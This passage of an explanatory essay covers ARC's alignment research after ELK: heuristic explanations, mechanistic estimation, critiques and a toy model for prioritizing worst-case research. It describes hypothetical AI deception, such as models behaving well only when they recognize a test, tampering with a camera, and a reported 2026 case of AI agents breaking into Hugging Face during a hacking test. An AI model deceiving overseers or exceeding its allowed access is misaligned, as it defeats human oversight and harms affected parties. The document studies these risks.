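This plan needs a definition of a reason. Later in 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a paper on formalizing the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until there is evidence of a connection. ARC called this formalization an open problem central to its approach to ELK. With a formal definition, finding reasons would become a well-posed search that a computer might carry out while the model trains. ARC also considered this a fairly modest goal for research on networks' internals, so failure would reveal an obstacle for the whole field.

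Matolcsi worked on this agenda from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very skeptical of it. His greatest fear was that some of a model's behavior has no explanation inside the model. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text usually did, and an explanation of the model has to include that as a brute fact. But if the explanation also includes as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, it can't be used to detect a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi saw no way to decide which brute facts to allow. He also worried that a search for explanations would waste its computing budget, for example by working out the theory of gravity behind facts that the model had merely memorized.

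He raised another difficulty, which also applies to the SmartVault. People explain many things by saying that a competent agent wants them that way. For example, they expect to find food in a shop because the staff's job is to stock the shelves. They could likewise explain why the camera shows a diamond by saying that a competent AI wants it to, but that would be true whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the camera.

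Christiano replied to these objections in 2026. He wrote that ARC no longer treats any fact about a purely computational system as inexplicable, and accepts brute facts only in data from the outside world. For example, it should be possible to work out from a chess program's internals how much less often it wins after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing many games. He admitted that this made the agenda look much more ambitious, but thought it also made the plan clearer and easier to prove wrong.

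Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has concentrated on estimating what a network will do without relying on samples of its behavior. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose someone wants to know whether whole numbers up to about a billion more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. They check 1,000 at random and find that 520 have an even number and 480 have an odd number. Sampling would suggest an even excess of about 4% across the whole range. A mechanistic estimate never assumes that unchecked numbers resemble checked ones. With no known reason for an excess, it starts at zero, and the 1,000 checked numbers change it only by their own excess of 40 in a billion.

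The same caution applies to a model that has behaved well in every test, because it may behave well only when it recognizes a test. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a working conjecture that for any type of network, some mechanistic method estimates at least as well as sampling does, on average across random networks of that type. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work by current and former ARC researchers, reports that methods using a model's internals beat simple sampling, and that the team then moved to theory on simpler networks with random weights. For these networks, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. A researcher who first interned at ARC in 2022 wrote that its theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since 2022.

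ARC hopes to monitor a powerful model's training, record the model's structure as it forms, and use that record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate. The monitoring has to happen during training because a finished network could, in principle, be too scrambled for anyone to work out how it functions.

ARC is still far from this goal. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks. The step that would lead back to ELK is the least developed. For that step, ARC would have to identify something like the presence of a diamond as whatever causes certain regularities in what people observe, and Christiano called his ideas about this "far from a complete story". The ARC researcher who described the current agenda wrote that mechanistic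 anomaly detection had mostly been set aside because nobody had turned it into a well-defined conjecture.

Christiano accepts this distance because he thinks the alignment problem comes mainly from people not understanding why networks work. Someone who understood a model could predict, for instance, that it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network at under 50%. If the bet is a bad one, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

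How well the 2021 forecasts turned out depends on how strictly one reads them. By the end of 2022 ARC had neither a solution nor a proof that none exists, and ELK is still unsolved. But ARC had replaced its picture of the problem within about a year, which could count as the change that Christiano gave a 25% chance. In 2026 he gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. That figure isn't comparable to his earlier 50%, which was for whether a solution is possible at all, with no deadline. Matolcsi reports that ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10% to 20% chance.

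### Whether ELK is a detour

Some critics think ELK research avoids the real problem. One complained that it consists of elaborate games about a very small part of AI safety, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could ignore any clever constraint. The critic also asked how trusting a reporter's answers differs from trusting the AI not to deceive people.

A defender replied that the causal diagrams only make the discussion concrete, and that much of the original work covers simple strategies and why they fail. The defender added that ELK has a wider purpose than the vault story suggests, because it addresses the limits of methods such as debate. As for trust, an honest reporter would let people keep the vault's powerful search and reject any plan that tampers with the camera. The critic is right that this only helps if training can produce an honest reporter, which is the problem ELK researchers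 are trying to solve.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave aside the complexity of human values and the question of what goals an AI should have. They hope it would be enough to know plain facts, such as whether people are alive and whether the cameras show what is really there, because people who stay safe can settle harder questions later. They acknowledge that solving ELK would not remove all the danger, since an AI trained on good judgments might still behave well in training and badly afterwards. But fixing that would also require a way to favor an honest system over a dishonest one with the same training score.

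Another critic expected that an AI's abilities would jump through something other than gradient descent, such as the AI finding new ways to think, and that its concepts would become uninterpretable to a reporter at the same moment. Christiano answered that ARC already considers such cases, including models that search for better strategies internally or design new algorithms. He had found real problems among them but no reason to give up, and he asked for an example of a way of thinking that would defeat ARC's approach. A third person objected that stating the problem concretely may be the hardest part, so researchers who work only on concrete difficulties will overlook dangers they can't yet describe. Christiano replied that current strategies still fail for more basic reasons. This seems a good reason to start with those failures, though solving them would not answer the objection.

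An easy fix for sycophancy doesn't support these critics. They think ELK is too small a part of a hard problem, whereas an optimist who cites the fix thinks the problem may not be hard.

### How much an easy fix changes the priorities

The value of worst-case research can be put as a product:

value = (chance that honesty fails to carry over) × (chance that theory helps if it fails) × (what is at stake)

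Suppose the first chance is 50%, the second is 10%, and the stakes are 100 units, so the value is 5 units. With the illustrative figures used earlier, an easy fix for sycophancy lowers the first chance to 47% on the skeptic's numbers, and the value falls by 6% to 4.7 units. On the optimist's numbers, the first chance falls to 30% and the value falls by 40% to 3 units. Honest answers on a good test of uncheckable questions would lower the first chance to 20% and the value by 60% to 2 units.

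Whether a new researcher should then work on something else depends on what the alternative is worth. Christiano says one of the main arguments against his own project is that existing methods probably could work but developers may apply them badly. An example can therefore treat improving existing methods as valuable mainly if honesty does carry over. Suppose 50 people work on the worst case and 500 on existing methods, and a newcomer's contribution is inversely proportional to the size of the group, so that joining the smaller group adds ten times as much. If existing methods are five times easier to improve, and honesty is as likely to carry over as not, an extra person on the worst case is worth twice as much as one on existing methods.

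| Evidence | Chance that honesty fails to carry over | Value of worst-case research | Worth of an extra person there, compared with existing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 5.0 | 2.0 times |
| Easy fix, skeptic's numbers | 47% | 4.7 | 1.8 times |
| Easy fix, optimist's numbers | 30% | 3.0 | 0.9 times |
| Honest answers to uncheckable questions | 20% | 2.0 | 0.5 times |

In this example, the newcomer should switch to existing methods once the chance that honesty fails drops below one in three. An easy fix for sycophancy lowers the chance that far on the optimist's numbers but not on the skeptic's. The number of people already at work matters as much. If the worst-case group grew from 50 to 100, the threshold for switching would rise to one in two, even with no new evidence about honesty.

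Christiano estimates a 20% to 30% chance that, before AI is broadly superhuman, existing methods for alignment and control will no longer be enough for developers to get competitive work out of an AI without its taking over. This estimate covers more than honesty, so it is only loosely comparable with the figures above. Multiplying 25% by ARC's 10% chance of success gives 2.5%. Christiano expects ARC to reduce the total risk by less than that, for example from 20% to 19.6%, because people might avoid a takeover in those cases anyway, by finding another method or agreeing not to build the dangerous systems. He still thinks that very few other projects are as valuable.

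Theory is less likely to help if time is short. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano took some hope from the fact that many algorithmic problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible. That gives little reason for hope if the answer is needed within ten years. If a shorter deadline cuts the chance that theory helps from 10% to 5%, the value of theory halves, which is a larger loss than an easy fix causes even on the optimist's numbers.

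A short deadline also makes it risky to postpone the research until existing methods fail. Christiano expects that any delay people achieved then would last months or years, not decades, and that immediate threats would take up most of their attention. He also doubts the failure would teach them much. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Christiano thinks there is no conceptually surprising difference between a model that does this for reward and one that would try to take over a government.

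Experiments might settle the question before theorists have spent much time on it. Suppose a test on uncheckable questions takes one year out of five, with the same probabilities as before, and count an extra person's five years of worst-case research as 1 unit at even odds. Five years on existing methods are then worth 0.5. A good result would make existing methods the better choice, at 0.8 against 0.4 for worst-case research, and a bad result would raise worst-case research to 1.6. The two results are equally likely, so choosing after the test is worth 1.2 on average. Someone who waits for the result without doing other work loses a fifth of the time and gets 0.96, slightly less than the 1 unit from working on theory for all five years regardless of the result. Someone who works on theory during the test year and then chooses gets 1.16. On the skeptic's numbers, a test of whether sycophancy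 is easy to fix would add nothing, because worst-case research would remain the better choice whatever the result.
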